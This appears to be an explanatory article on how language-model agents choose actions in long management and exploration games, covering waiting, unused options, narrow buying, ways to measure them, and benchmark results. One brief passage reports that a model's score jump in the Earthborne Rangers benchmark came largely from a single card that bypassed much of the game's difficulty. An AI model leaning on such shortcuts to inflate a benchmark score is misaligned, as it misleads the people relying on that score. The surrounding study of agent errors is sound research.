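# Waiting, unused options and narrow choices: how language-model agents pick actions in sequential games

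## What are these biases, and in what kind of game do they appear?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, picks a long series of actions instead of answering a single question. Researchers often test these agents in games of management, trade or exploration that last dozens or hundreds of turns. One such game, Mini Amusement Parks, puts the agent in charge of a theme park. In some games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, built attractions in poor spots, sold them after the first disappointing day, concluded that the park could not grow, and waited out the remaining days. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) read the agents' records by hand and judged that conclusion premature.

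Three tendencies recur in such records. Agents wait when they could afford to act, leave useful options unused, and buy a narrow range of things. Some of the unused options are cheap. Sonnet, for example, never hired a clown, who costs $60 a day and cheers up guests in queues. GPT-5 bought narrowly, putting up as many as ten copies of one ride, usually a roller coaster. The three tendencies do not always occur together. GPT-5 waited on only 2.65% of its turns in the longer version of the game, while Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro waited on more than 40%. "Bias" here means a consistent tendency in an agent's choices, whatever the motive, since an agent may wait by mistake or to save for something better.

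### How an agent takes a turn

A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in software, called a harness, that writes out the current state of the task, prompts the model for an action, carries out the action and repeats the process with the new state. The agents in Mini Amusement Parks used a common form of this loop called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". In response to the prompt, the model writes a thought, then the name of an action, then the details the action needs. The game runs the action and returns an observation, which is the new state plus an error message if the move was illegal.

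Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reproduce one such observation, from the fifth step of a 100-day game. The park had $387 in cash, one carousel, a drink shop, a food shop, a janitor and a clown. Thirty guests had visited, revenue was $213 and expenses were $122. The food shop had stocked 20 meals and sold 19. The agent might reasonably think that the food shop is about to run short and raise its daily order. It could also build something, or let the day run. A trajectory is the full record of a game, with the state, thought, action and outcome of every turn. Because it includes the thoughts, a reader can compare what the model wrote with what it then did.

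Games like this are sequential, meaning that each choice changes the situation for the next one. A carousel built on day 3 still draws guests on day 40, and the money spent on it is not available for a roller coaster on day 4. Many of these games also keep changing whether or not the agent acts, a feature that *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated marketplace, says older agent tests lack. The wait action is a legal move that changes nothing itself and lets time pass. When the player waits in the theme park, the gates still open, guests spend, wages fall due and the paths get dirty, and the player loses that day's one chance to change something.

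Most choices in such a game have a delayed reward, meaning that they pay off late. Suppose an agent builds a carousel for $250. The game values a ride at its resale price, 66% of what it cost, so the park's value immediately drops by $85. The carousel in the recorded state took in $64 that day and cost $15 to run. At $49 a day, before wages and repairs, it recovers the loss on its second day, and the rest is gain. Research takes far longer to pay off. At medium speed, a day of research costs $8,000 and adds $3,000 to the park's value, so the park's value falls by $5,000 a day until the research unlocks something, which the player must then pay to build. An agent that judged each move by the next day's score would never start research. The problem is general enough that *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) devotes a business simulation, SMB Bench,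 to it.

The agent must also find out what works. Exploitation means picking the option that has done best so far, and exploration means trying a different one to learn how good it is. In the theme park, building a $600 Ferris wheel to see how it does and then selling it loses $204 and uses up two days' actions. Exploring too little can also hurt results, which is easier to see in a game where practice doesn't count toward the score. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played an obscure wilderness card game, Earthborne Rangers, and only the final 20% of playthroughs counted. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck. The choice of background, specialty and role alone allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Yet the models spent between half and all of their practice playthroughs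 on a single type. They tried so few others that they had little basis for judging whether that type was a good one.

### The rules of Mini Amusement Parks

The agents' manual describes a park of 20 by 20 tiles with an entrance, an exit, a path between them and some water. Each morning the player takes one action, and then guests spend the day in the park. Easy mode lasts 50 days and medium mode 100. The player can place, move or remove an item, change a price or a shop's stock order, survey the guests, or wait. Medium mode adds a command for research. Each of these uses the day's only action, so a park can never contain more items than the number of days played.

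The player chooses among three types of ride (carousel, Ferris wheel, roller coaster), three of shop (drink, food, specialty) and three of staff (janitor, mechanic, specialist). Each type has four tiers, coloured yellow, blue, green and red in order of price, which makes 36 different purchases. Easy mode offers all of them from the first day. Medium mode offers only the nine yellow ones at first, and the player must unlock the other 27 through research.

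Rides matter most because their combined capacity limits how many guests can come. A park without rides gets no guests. The two cheapest tiers compare as follows.

| Ride | Building cost | Capacity | Excitement | Highest ticket price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow carousel | $250 | 6 | 1 | $4 |
| Yellow Ferris wheel | $600 | 10 | 2 | $5 |
| Yellow roller coaster | $1,000 | 4 | 3 | $10 |
| Blue carousel | $1,500 | 14 | 4 | $6 |
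| Blue Ferris wheel | $7,500 | 20 | 5 | $7 |
| Blue roller coaster | $18,000 | 12 | 7 | $20 |

A blue roller coaster costs twelve times as much as a blue carousel and carries fewer people, though the player can charge each rider more. Roller coasters also break down most often. A red roller coaster, at the far end of the list, costs $100,000.

Capacity determines how many people consider a visit, and the park's rating determines how many of them come in. The rating rises with exciting rides and guests who leave happy, and falls with dirt, breakdowns and rides that are on average too tame or too wild. The manual warns that several rides of the same type and tier bring diminishing returns for the rating, and that guests prefer attractions they have not yet visited, so a player who keeps buying the same ride is going against its advice.

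Shops and staff keep guests from leaving early. Guests get hungrier and thirstier through the day, including while they queue, and a shop that runs out of stock annoys the guests it turns away. Unsold stock is lost overnight. Specialty shops are souvenir shops at the yellow tier, information booths at blue, cash machines at green and billboards at red. Guests visit them only when they pass by, so their location matters a lot. Janitors clean, mechanics repair, and specialists range from the yellow-tier clown to a red-tier vendor who brings food and drink to people in line.

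The player sets a research speed and a list of topics. Slow research costs $2,000 a day, medium $8,000 and fast $32,000. Research continues each day without further commands until the money runs out, every topic on the list is complete, or the player changes the settings. Within each topic, the blue tier opens first, then green, then red.

The manual contradicts itself about whether agents can research staff. It explains at length that staff tiers need research too, and the game state lists janitors, mechanics and specialists as topics, but the manual's entry for the research command allows only the three rides and three shops. An agent that followed that entry exactly would never research staff, so the rarity of staff research is somewhat weaker evidence of a blind spot than it first appears.

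The randomness comes from the guests, who arrive with varying amounts of money, energy, hunger, thirst and happiness. They follow general patterns, such as heading for food when hungry, but pick the particular shop or ride by chance. To measure the effect of this randomness, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replayed identical sequences of actions ten times. Daily revenue varied most between replays, and the park's total value varied much less. The variation also shrank as guest numbers grew. One bad day in a small early park is therefore poor evidence about a new ride, and an agent that sells the ride the next morning is probably reacting to noise.

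The score is the park's value on the last day: cash, plus the resale price of all rides and shops, plus a credit for each day of research. The recorded state from the fifth step shows the sum at work. A carousel, a drink shop and a food shop had cost $250, $100 and $200, the park had done no research, and the game put its value at

387 + 0.66 × (250 + 100 + 200) = 750 dollars.

Staff add nothing to this total directly. A janitor or a clown costs money on the day of hiring and earns it back only through more and happier guests, which may be part of why agents neglect staff.

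### The test runs and their scores

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested six language models on three park layouts, with three games per layout, so each model played nine games in each mode. The prompt contained the objective, the settings, the whole manual, and only the last five states and actions. On day 60 of a medium game, an agent could see what it had done since day 55, but it had no record of its reasons for earlier actions unless they were still evident in the park. In the main runs, the agents had no practice beforehand.

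For comparison, the team trained two small game-playing systems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error over millions of steps. One had the same controls as the language models. The other chose only what to do and what to buy, while simple fixed rules set the location, the price and the stock order.

| System | Easy mode (% of human ceiling) | Medium mode (% of human ceiling) |
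|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80 ± 8.49 | 4.44 ± 4.01 |
| Grok 4 | 2.82 ± 4.50 | 0.44 ± 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28 ± 2.02 | 1.06 ± 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 ± 2.78 | 0.52 ± 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 0.27 ± 0.21 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 0.44 ± 0.47 |
| PPO, simplified controls | 7.83 ± 4.33 | 2.08 ± 1.76 |
| PPO, full controls | 0.50 ± 0.49 | 0.25 ± 0.23 |

Each percentage is the average of the percentages for the individual layouts. GPT-5's 8.80% in easy mode, for example, is the average of 6.3%, 12.1% and 8.0% of the human value on the three maps. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, and for most of the models they are about as large as the scores. Grok 4, Sonnet and Gemini played only nine games each, so their order in easy mode means very little. GPT-5's lead in medium mode is more reliable.

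The 100% mark needs more care than any other number here because it comes from people who played the game on a public website, where they could retry layouts freely, practise in a sandbox and share strategies. The typical player peaked after five or six complete games, whereas an agent started each game with no memory of the last one. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the human figure an aspirational ceiling and do not offer it as a like-for-like comparison. They have no score for first-time players who have read the manual once, who would be the best comparison for GPT-5.

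The top human scores may also have changed. In one version of the paper's abstract, people are ahead by 6.5 times in easy mode and 9.8 times in medium, but the scores above give ratios of about 11 and 23. Scores on a public leaderboard tend to rise as people keep playing, which could explain the difference.

Every language model except GPT-5 Nano did worse relative to the ceiling in medium mode, which lasts 100 days, than in easy mode, which lasts 50. Part of the drop comes from a higher ceiling, since skilled people earn more in 100 days than in 50. But GPT-5 ended the longer game with slightly more money on only one of the three layouts. On another, its parks ended at $79,194 on average after 100 days, against $154,456 after 50. Medium mode also has locked tiers and research to pay for, and GPT-5 did not make up for these in the extra time.

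The scores don't measure the three tendencies either, because other mistakes also affect them. Badly placed rides lowered the scores a great deal, as did research that the agents began too early or aimed at something they could not afford. GPT-5 hardly ever waited and still finished medium mode below 5% of the ceiling, so waiting can explain little of its shortfall. The simplified PPO system, which used fixed rules to choose locations, prices and stock, beat every language model except GPT-5 in both modes, which suggests that those choices matter to the scores too. Learning about waiting or narrow buying requires looking at the agents' individual choices in the trajectories.

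The game comes from Skyfall AI, a startup whose founders want to build an "AI CEO" and consider large language models too limited for the job. One founder, Sam Pasupalak, co-authored the theme-park study. In Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, he says the company's own AI did well at the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Skyfall therefore benefits when language models score poorly. However, the team has released the game's code, so anyone can repeat the runs, and its results don't include a score for a Skyfall system.

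All six language models date from 2025. The study's July 2026 revision reports the same six, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on this game. Evidence from other long games is mixed. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars. The Decoder reported that only three models finished with more than that.

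Results like these can change quickly, as they did in Earthborne Rangers. In July 2026 the models were far below an expert player and did not improve with practice. By December, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models from GPT-6 Astra onward were scoring above the median human on average and sometimes matching the best. The human players had ten playthroughs, as the models did, and nearly the same information, so the comparison is much fairer than the theme park's. Much of GPT-6 Astra's first jump in score came from a single card that let it skip much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI has since banned the card and publishes the model's score without it. A 2026 model might well run a better theme park than GPT-5 did, so the percentages in the table are best read as results for 2025 models with a five-turn memory.

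## How can a bias be told from a sensible choice?

Waiting is sometimes the right move, so the many waits by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not by themselves show that either model played badly. A player with $300 has to save for a $1,000 roller coaster, and the manual advises keeping enough cash after each action to restock the shops.

An agent may also have good reason to leave an option unused. Surveys cost $500 per guest, twice the price of the cheapest ride. A yellow Ferris wheel is a poor purchase in a park with few guests, because rides with more seats wait longer for passengers to board, which lengthens the queue. Repeatedly buying one kind of item can also be sensible. A manager who finds that roller coasters, with their higher ticket prices, earn more than other rides may reasonably build several, until the penalty for duplicates cancels the advantage.

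To show that an agent is biased, a researcher has to compare each of its choices with the alternatives it had at that moment and find that it repeatedly errs in the same direction.

### Measures

The simplest measure is the wait rate:

wait rate = turns on which the agent waited ÷ all turns

It treats a day when the park had no money the same as a day when it had plenty. A better measure counts only the waits that cost the agent something:

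avoidable wait rate = avoidable waits ÷ turns with a worthwhile affordable action

An action is worthwhile if it leads to a higher expected final score than waiting. Both scores depend on the moves that follow. In-game research, for example, is worthwhile only if the player later builds what it unlocks. Anyone estimating these scores therefore has to say whether they assume the agent's own later play or a better player's.

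Action coverage measures how much of the menu the agent has tried. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, use it for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several buttons that pay out random amounts and has to learn which pays best:

coverage at step t = distinct actions tried by step t ÷ actions available

The list of actions is obvious in a bandit problem but not in the theme park. A medium-mode player who has bought all nine yellow items and researched nothing has 100% coverage if only unlocked items count, and 25% if all 36 items count.

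Item concentration measures how far purchases bunch on one type. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type, then

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

effective number of types = 1 ÷ concentration

Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. With four types in equal shares, the concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. With a single type, both are 1.

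Regret is the amount an agent loses by not always picking the best option. In a bandit problem, it is the gap between the average payouts of the best button and the button the agent pressed, added up over all turns. If the best button pays $1.00 on average and the agent presses a $0.60 button 20 times, its regret is $8. Regret helps interpret coverage, since an agent that skips only bad buttons has low coverage and no regret. Calculating regret requires knowing the best option. Nobody knows the best way to play the theme park game, so researchers can only estimate regret there by comparing the agent with a reference player.

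### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs a park for 100 days in a game. It acts on 58 days and waits on 42, so its wait rate is 42%. On 12 of the 42 days it can't afford any worthwhile action, so the other 30 waits are avoidable. If a worthwhile action is available on each of the 58 days it acts, the agent has 58 + 30 = 88 opportunities and misses 30 of them, or 34%.

The share of missed opportunities depends on the assumption about the 58 days. Suppose that on eight of them the agent made a bad purchase when waiting was the best move. It would then have had only 80 opportunities and missed 37.5% of them. Another agent could also wait on 42% of days without any avoidable waits, if its park had too little money to do anything useful on the days it waited.

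The invented agent ends up with 10 roller coasters, 1 carousel and 1 Ferris wheel. Its concentration is

(10/12)² + (1/12)² + (1/12)² = 102/144 ≈ 0.71

and the effective number of types is about 1.4, much closer to one type than to three. Its coverage of the three ride types is 100%, because it bought each of them once. Coverage would miss this agent's narrow buying completely.

The result also depends on what counts as a type. If five of the coasters are yellow and five are blue, and each colour counts as a separate type, concentration falls to 0.36 and the effective number rises to 2.8. To prove that even a high concentration is a mistake, a researcher would have to show that the tenth coaster added less to the score than another ride would have.

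The manual's prices make it possible to test a single wait. Suppose the agent waited with 60 days left, counting that day, when it could have afforded a yellow carousel. The ride has to earn back the $85 lost on resale, so it needs to add

85 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.42 dollars of profit a day.

The carousel in the recorded game state from day 5 cleared $49, about 35 times as much. A second carousel might earn less because the two would share some guests, but it would have to do very badly to earn less than $1.42. Cash was not a good reason to hold back in that state either, because buying a carousel would have left $137, enough to cover another day of expenses like the previous day's $122 even if no guest spent anything.

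On the last day of the game, however, waiting would be better, because the carousel would have only that day to earn back its $85. It would earn $49 and so lower the final score by $36.

Saving for something bigger is harder to assess. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a player has $900, earns $91 a day and is saving for a $1,000 roller coaster. By waiting, the player can buy it on the third morning. If the player first buys a $250 carousel that adds $49 a day, the park has $650 left and earns $140 a day, so the player can buy the coaster on the fourth morning. Buying the carousel first loses one day of the coaster's earnings but adds the carousel's earnings for the rest of the game. Saving up is therefore a good explanation for a wait only when the purchase the agent passed up would have delayed a much better one for a long time.

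### What to compare an agent with

Such calculations work for a carousel. For a whole game, researchers compare the agent with a reference player, and what the comparison shows depends on which reference player they choose.

The lowest baseline is a rule that always waits. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee trade, includes a firm that only waits, which loses $2,806 over 90 days, and one that follows fixed rules, which earns $3,163 on average. An agent that scores close to the always-wait firm has gained almost nothing by acting, but the comparison cannot show which of its waits were wrong.

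Comparing an agent with a simple rule is a more demanding test, because an agent that loses has missed something that took little intelligence to find. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models lost to simple rules for exploring and then exploiting, on every task and with every budget of moves tested. Researchers can also let a rule make just one of the agent's decisions, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did with the choice of where to build in the theme park. Their rule chose among the four empty tiles closest to the entrance and existing buildings, favouring tiles beside more water for rides and tiles beside more path for specialty shops. On one easy-mode layout, GPT-5's average final value rose from $168,727 to $445,397 when the rule chose the tiles, so much of its shortfall there came from where it built. On another easy-mode layout, the average fell from $38,655 to $26,673.

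Expert humans' final scores show how much better a player can do, but not which decisions made the difference. The theme park game's public leaderboard also collects players' moves. Those moves could show how often humans wait, which would be more useful than their scores for judging the agents' waiting.

Look-ahead with a perfect simulator, here a copy of the game itself, is the closest thing to a test of individual choices. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano propose five ways to play the next four days, ran each in the copy, and took the first action of the best one. This raised the model's scores. The method would still miss some mistakes, because it only tests options the model proposes. Four days are also enough for a carousel to earn back its cost but usually too few for research to do so, so a four-day look-ahead would tend to treat a refusal to start research as sensible.

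### When agents take each kind of action

A wait rate also doesn't show when an agent waits. Two agents may both wait on 42 days, one in short spells between purchases and the other in a single stretch at the end after giving up. An action-frequency profile shows the timing by giving, for each step of the game, the share of games in which the agent took each kind of action.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) drew such profiles for five models in a grid game. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. Besides moving, it can scan to see further for one step, measure to reveal hidden squares nearby, or interact with the square in front of it. These three actions use energy, and moves fail more often when energy is low. Hazards spread as the game goes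 on, the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps, and some of what it sees is wrong.

Most of the models scanned and measured early and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini scanned and measured much more than the others at the start and interacted more later. Qwen3, run without a reasoning mode, hardly scanned or measured. It spent its early steps and most of its energy interacting with squares whose effects it did not know.

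The table gives the share of games each model won, out of 50 for each grid size, and the average number of steps in the games it won.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48%, 35 steps | 40%, 51 steps | 26%, 85 steps |
| GPT-5 mini | 34%, 23 steps | 22%, 32 steps | 30%, 42 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50%, 43 steps | 28%, 37 steps | 38%, 73 steps |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48%, 31 steps | 42%, 55 steps | 32%, 53 steps |
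| Qwen3 | 2%, 110 steps | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3's profile looks like a harmful habit, since the model won only one of 150 games. It is less clear whether GPT-5 mini's heavy early scanning helped or hurt. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the scanning saved steps later, but the step counts leave out lost games, and GPT-5 mini won fewer games than GPT-5.2 on the two smaller grids. If it mostly won the easy games, it would look quick whatever its strategy.

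The profiles also change with the agent's situation. As the agents collected keys, they generally scanned and measured less, and several interacted much more right after getting the third key. Interacting more at that point is sensible, because opening the door requires it. A researcher who only counted actions over the whole game might mistake this increase for a general preference for interacting.

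### Scoring errors from the moves alone

A profile shows what an agent did, but not whether each action was wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built a game in which a program can identify errors without reading the agent's reasoning or assuming one best strategy. The program marks a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it.

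The agent walks around a grid and learns what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent wins by completing a final goal task. Tasks have random names such as D7UX, so the model cannot guess their order from general knowledge. A task is ready once the agent has found it and met its requirements. At every step the program works out which squares are worth heading for:

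| Situation | Squares worth heading for | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited squares known to be reachable | Explore |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready and no reachable square is unvisited | The ready tasks | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready and some reachable squares are unvisited | Both the tasks and the unvisited squares | Either |

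Completing a task or entering a new square is progress and never counts as an error. Any other move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any target square.

This rule has a gap. With targets at both ends of a corridor, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, so it could walk back and forth forever without an error. Park and colleagues close the gap with a "stale score", which starts again from zero whenever the agent makes progress:

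stale score = loops closed + extra uses of a connection + extra visits to a square

The number of loops is the number of different connections the agent has used, minus the number of different squares it has visited, plus one. Uses of a connection and visits to a square count as extra from the third onwards, because walking into a dead end and back out uses each connection twice. When there are several targets, a move that brings the agent closer to one of them is still an error if it raises the stale score. An agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and goes up, back, down and back makes its first error on the fourth move, when it stands on the middle square for the third time.

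The exploration error rate is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps on which exploring was an acceptable choice. The exploitation error rate is calculated in the same way for exploiting. When either choice was acceptable, a bad move counts towards both rates.

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate predicted success well: a straight line relating its logarithm to the success rate accounted for 94.7% of the differences between models, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. Park and colleagues point out that the design of the game explains part of this, because an agent has to find the tasks before it can complete them. The result does not mean that exploration matters this much in every game.

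Comparing two successful models is more useful for telling a bias from a style. In the second half of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for the goal through squares it knew, even when an equally short route would have shown it new ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept exploring on the way. Both tendencies were consistent, and both models won every game.

The method has limits. An agent's route determines how often it meets each situation, so two models' error rates come from different mixtures of situations, and the same model's rates can vary from run to run. Park and colleagues therefore use the rates to describe behaviour, not to rank models. The game also has no wait action. Its program can measure the distance to every target, but the theme park has no comparable measure of whether a purchase brings the player closer to a good final score.

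### Bias or lack of skill?

When an agent makes a proven error, it may be unable to work out the better choice, or it may be able to but still tend to choose a worse one. Researchers disagree about which explanation matters more.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) supports the first explanation. It measures how much an agent could have earned by making perfect use of what it had discovered. Suppose the best possible reward is 100, perfect use of the agent's discoveries would earn 70, and the agent earned 60. Poor exploration then accounts for 30 of the missing points and poor exploitation for 10. In the study's tests, models with stronger reasoning and language abilities tended to explore better, as one would expect if exploring is a skill.

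Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. When the models only had to use existing data to choose the best option, all of them did worse than simple linear regression. An agent may therefore do badly because it can't pick the best option from its data, even if it isn't reluctant to explore.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), however, shows that training can make a model explore less. The study placed agents in environments without a specific task and measured what share of preset checkpoints they reached. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks. The model probably learned a habit of going straight for the task, although the training could also have damaged its ability to explore. Schmied and colleagues found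 a more direct sign of a bias. The small models they tested often worked out the right choice and then made a different one.

Both explanations can be true of the same agent. Reading its records is a good way to find possible examples of either. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues noticed this way that Sonnet gave up on its park too early. But a reader of a finished game knows how it ended, sees only one course of events, and has only the model's written thoughts to explain its choices. Repeated runs and controlled changes can provide stronger evidence.

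Repeated runs separate a consistent error from an erratic one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose building is the right choice in a saved state of the theme park, and score a build as 1 and a wait as 0. If the agent waits in 27 of 30 trials, its average is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.9² = 0.81 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so bias makes up 90% of the error. If it waits in 15 of 30 trials, both parts are 0.25, so half of the error is variance. The calculation needs a known right answer, as Hägele and colleagues stress, so researchers must first show that the wait was avoidable. It also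 can't separate a preference from a lack of skill, because an agent that always makes the same arithmetic mistake can wait as consistently as one that prefers waiting.

Controlled experiments can help tell a bias from a sensible choice. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running list of the squares it had visited, the squares it could still explore and the tasks that were ready. Although the model could have worked all of this out from earlier messages, its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053 with the list, and its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. Most of its apparent reluctance to explore was therefore due to trouble keeping track of this information.

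Changing only the task names gave a less uniform result. When Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with cooking terms such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta", GPT-4.1 explored better and won 45% of its games instead of 15%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration error rate rose from 0.181 to 0.241, while its success rate stayed at 25%. The change appears to have affected the two models' exploration in opposite ways, though each figure comes from only 20 games.

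Changing the game can also show that an agent is behaving sensibly. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, GPT-5 mini never used the measuring action, which reveals hidden squares, until some squares were hidden, and then it measured 2.6 times a game on average. The win rates from these tests are much less reliable, because each comes from five games and a single win changes it by 20 percentage points.

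Because the theme park's code is public, researchers could test waiting in the same way. They could restart Sonnet many times from the morning it gave up, changing only the cash or the number of days left. An agent that waits because it is saving should wait less when it has more money, and one that understands the resale rule should wait more as the last day approaches. If Sonnet waited equally often in every version, neither saving nor the approaching end of the game could explain its waiting.

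## How often do agents wait when they could act?

In the medium mode of the theme-park game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each waited on more than 40% of their turns, letting more than 360 of the 900 days pass without changing anything. GPT-5 waited on 2.65% of its turns, or about 24 days. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list the three most consistent failures in these games as excessive waiting, poor research choices and badly placed attractions.

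They don't give wait rates for the other three models or say how many waits were avoidable. But the game never forces a player to wait. Even a player with no cash can move a ride to a better spot for free, and Sonnet's rides were often in poor spots. Sonnet tended to sell a ride and build a new one instead, which cost a third of the price each time.

The records show two reasons for long waits. Gemini and Grok 4 were saving for research, while Sonnet had decided that its park could not grow.

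### Saving for research too early

Gemini and Grok 4 built small parks and then waited until they could pay for a single step of research. Research unlocks better rides, but a small park earns so little that saving for it takes a very long time.

The recorded game state from day 5 shows how long. The park had $387 and was making $91 a day. The slowest research costs $2,000 a day, so an agent that only waited would need

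(2,000 − 387) ÷ 91 ≈ 17.7, or 18 days

to afford one day of it. Suppose the agent first spends $250 on a second carousel, and the new ride clears $49 a day as the first one did. The park then has $137 and makes $140 a day, and the agent needs

(2,000 − 137) ÷ 140 ≈ 13.3, or 14 days.

Buying the carousel gets the agent to its research four days sooner and leaves it with an extra ride. The two carousels would share some guests, but the new one needs to add only about $13 a day for the agent to reach $2,000 as soon as it would by waiting. So even if research were the agent's only goal, waiting was probably slower. GPT-5 usually followed the better order, building until its profits could support research.

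Gemini and Grok 4 often got no benefit from the research they saved for. Grok 4 sometimes lost track of what it was researching. It paid for a step on one topic, saved up over several turns and then paid for a step on another, so it made no progress on either. Models other than GPT-5 researched the blue roller coaster in 14 games but didn't build it in 13 of them, because it costs $18,000. Because these waits had a purpose, they look better in a single day's record than over a whole game.

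### Giving up on growth

Sonnet's long waits followed a different pattern. It gave up on expansion after early disappointments and waited until the game ended.

The test in which a simple rule chose the building sites suggests that Sonnet was wrong to give up, because what it took for a limit of the game was partly the result of where it had chosen to build. In easy mode, the rule raised the average final value of Sonnet's parks from $20,083 to $121,672 on one layout and from $72,763 to $101,229 on another. On the third, the average fell slightly, from $11,738 to $10,832. Each average covers only three games with very different results, so the exact gains are unreliable, but Sonnet's parks could clearly grow well beyond their usual size when the rule picked the locations.

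An agent that is saving waits in spells, and each spell should end in a purchase. An agent that has given up waits in one block that lasts until the final day, so the cost depends on how early it stops. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't say how much of the 40% came from each pattern. (In separate runs where Sonnet carried notes from a practice session, it also fell into waiting after repeated formatting errors, which is a problem of a different sort.)

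In both patterns, the agent gives a reason for waiting in its written thoughts, even if the reason is poor. In a stranger case, from the trading game CoffeeBench, the agent's thoughts stayed sensible but it still did nothing.

### The coffee market

CoffeeBench comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA. It simulates six firms over 90 days. Two farmers grow coffee beans, two roasters buy and roast them, and two retailers sell the roasted coffee to consumers. A language model runs each firm and tries to maximise that firm's net income, which is revenue minus the cost of goods, running costs and interest. The model under test always runs the same firm, Roaster A.

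The coffee comes in two grades, ordinary and specialty. In the first version of the game, from June 2026, a farmer could produce up to 30 kg of ordinary beans a day at $2 per kg and 10 kg of specialty beans at $10 per kg. Roasting cost $3 or $5 per kg and reduced the beans' weight by 15% to 18%. Consumers would pay at most $30 per kg for ordinary coffee and $80 for specialty. A roaster could process 50 kg of beans a day and paid $30 a day in fixed costs whether it worked or not.

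To earn anything, a roaster has to find a farmer's listing, make an offer, roast the beans when they arrive, list the roasted coffee and accept a retailer's offer. It also has to pay its own invoices. If it stops at any of these steps, its income ends within days.

The profit on one batch can be large compared with the fixed costs. Suppose a roaster buys 10 kg of specialty beans at the farmer's cost, for $100, and spends $50 roasting them into 8.2 kg of coffee. At $40 per kg, half of what consumers would pay, it sells the batch for $328 and makes $178, enough to cover almost six days of fixed costs. Sugiura and colleagues use the same prices for a deliberately optimistic estimate of what a roaster could earn. Assuming the two roasters share the market equally, they estimated about $23,800 for June over the 90 days.

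Agents in this game can take many actions in a day, and the wait command ends the day, though an incoming message or offer can wake the agent again before evening. Every agent therefore waits often, including the good ones, so the wait rate used for the theme park would mean little here. It is more useful to count idle days, when the firm does nothing but wait.

### Claude Haiku 4.5's idle drift

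Most of the models that Sugiura and colleagues tested in June had no idle days. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, averaged about 40 idle days over its three runs and lost $630. A rule that always waited lost $2,765. The fixed cost of $30 a day accounts for $2,700 of that, and the rest is presumably starting stock that spoiled.

All the models, including Haiku, did better than the always-wait rule. Haiku lost $630 after paying $2,700 in fixed costs, so its trading brought in about $2,070, or $41 for each of its roughly 50 active days. If it had kept trading at that rate on its 40 idle days, it would have earned roughly $1,650 more and finished with a profit of about $1,000. This estimate is rough, because business may already have been getting worse when Haiku stopped, but idleness could still account for its whole loss.

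Sugiura and colleagues call this failure "idle-drift". In their conference abstract, they describe an agent that continues to reason coherently but repeatedly stays inactive. Their example is Haiku's reasoning from day 26 of one run, when the drift began. Haiku still wrote a sensible account of its business, then waited.

Any single wait is easy to defend, because a roaster that has just placed an order may have nothing useful to do until the next morning. But a shortage of goods can't explain weeks of inactivity. In the June game, beans took two days to grow, and each delivery and each roast took one day, so growing, delivery, roasting and a second delivery took only five days in total. A shortage of cash might explain more of the waiting, because buyers can agree to pay much later, but a roaster can buy its beans on similar terms.

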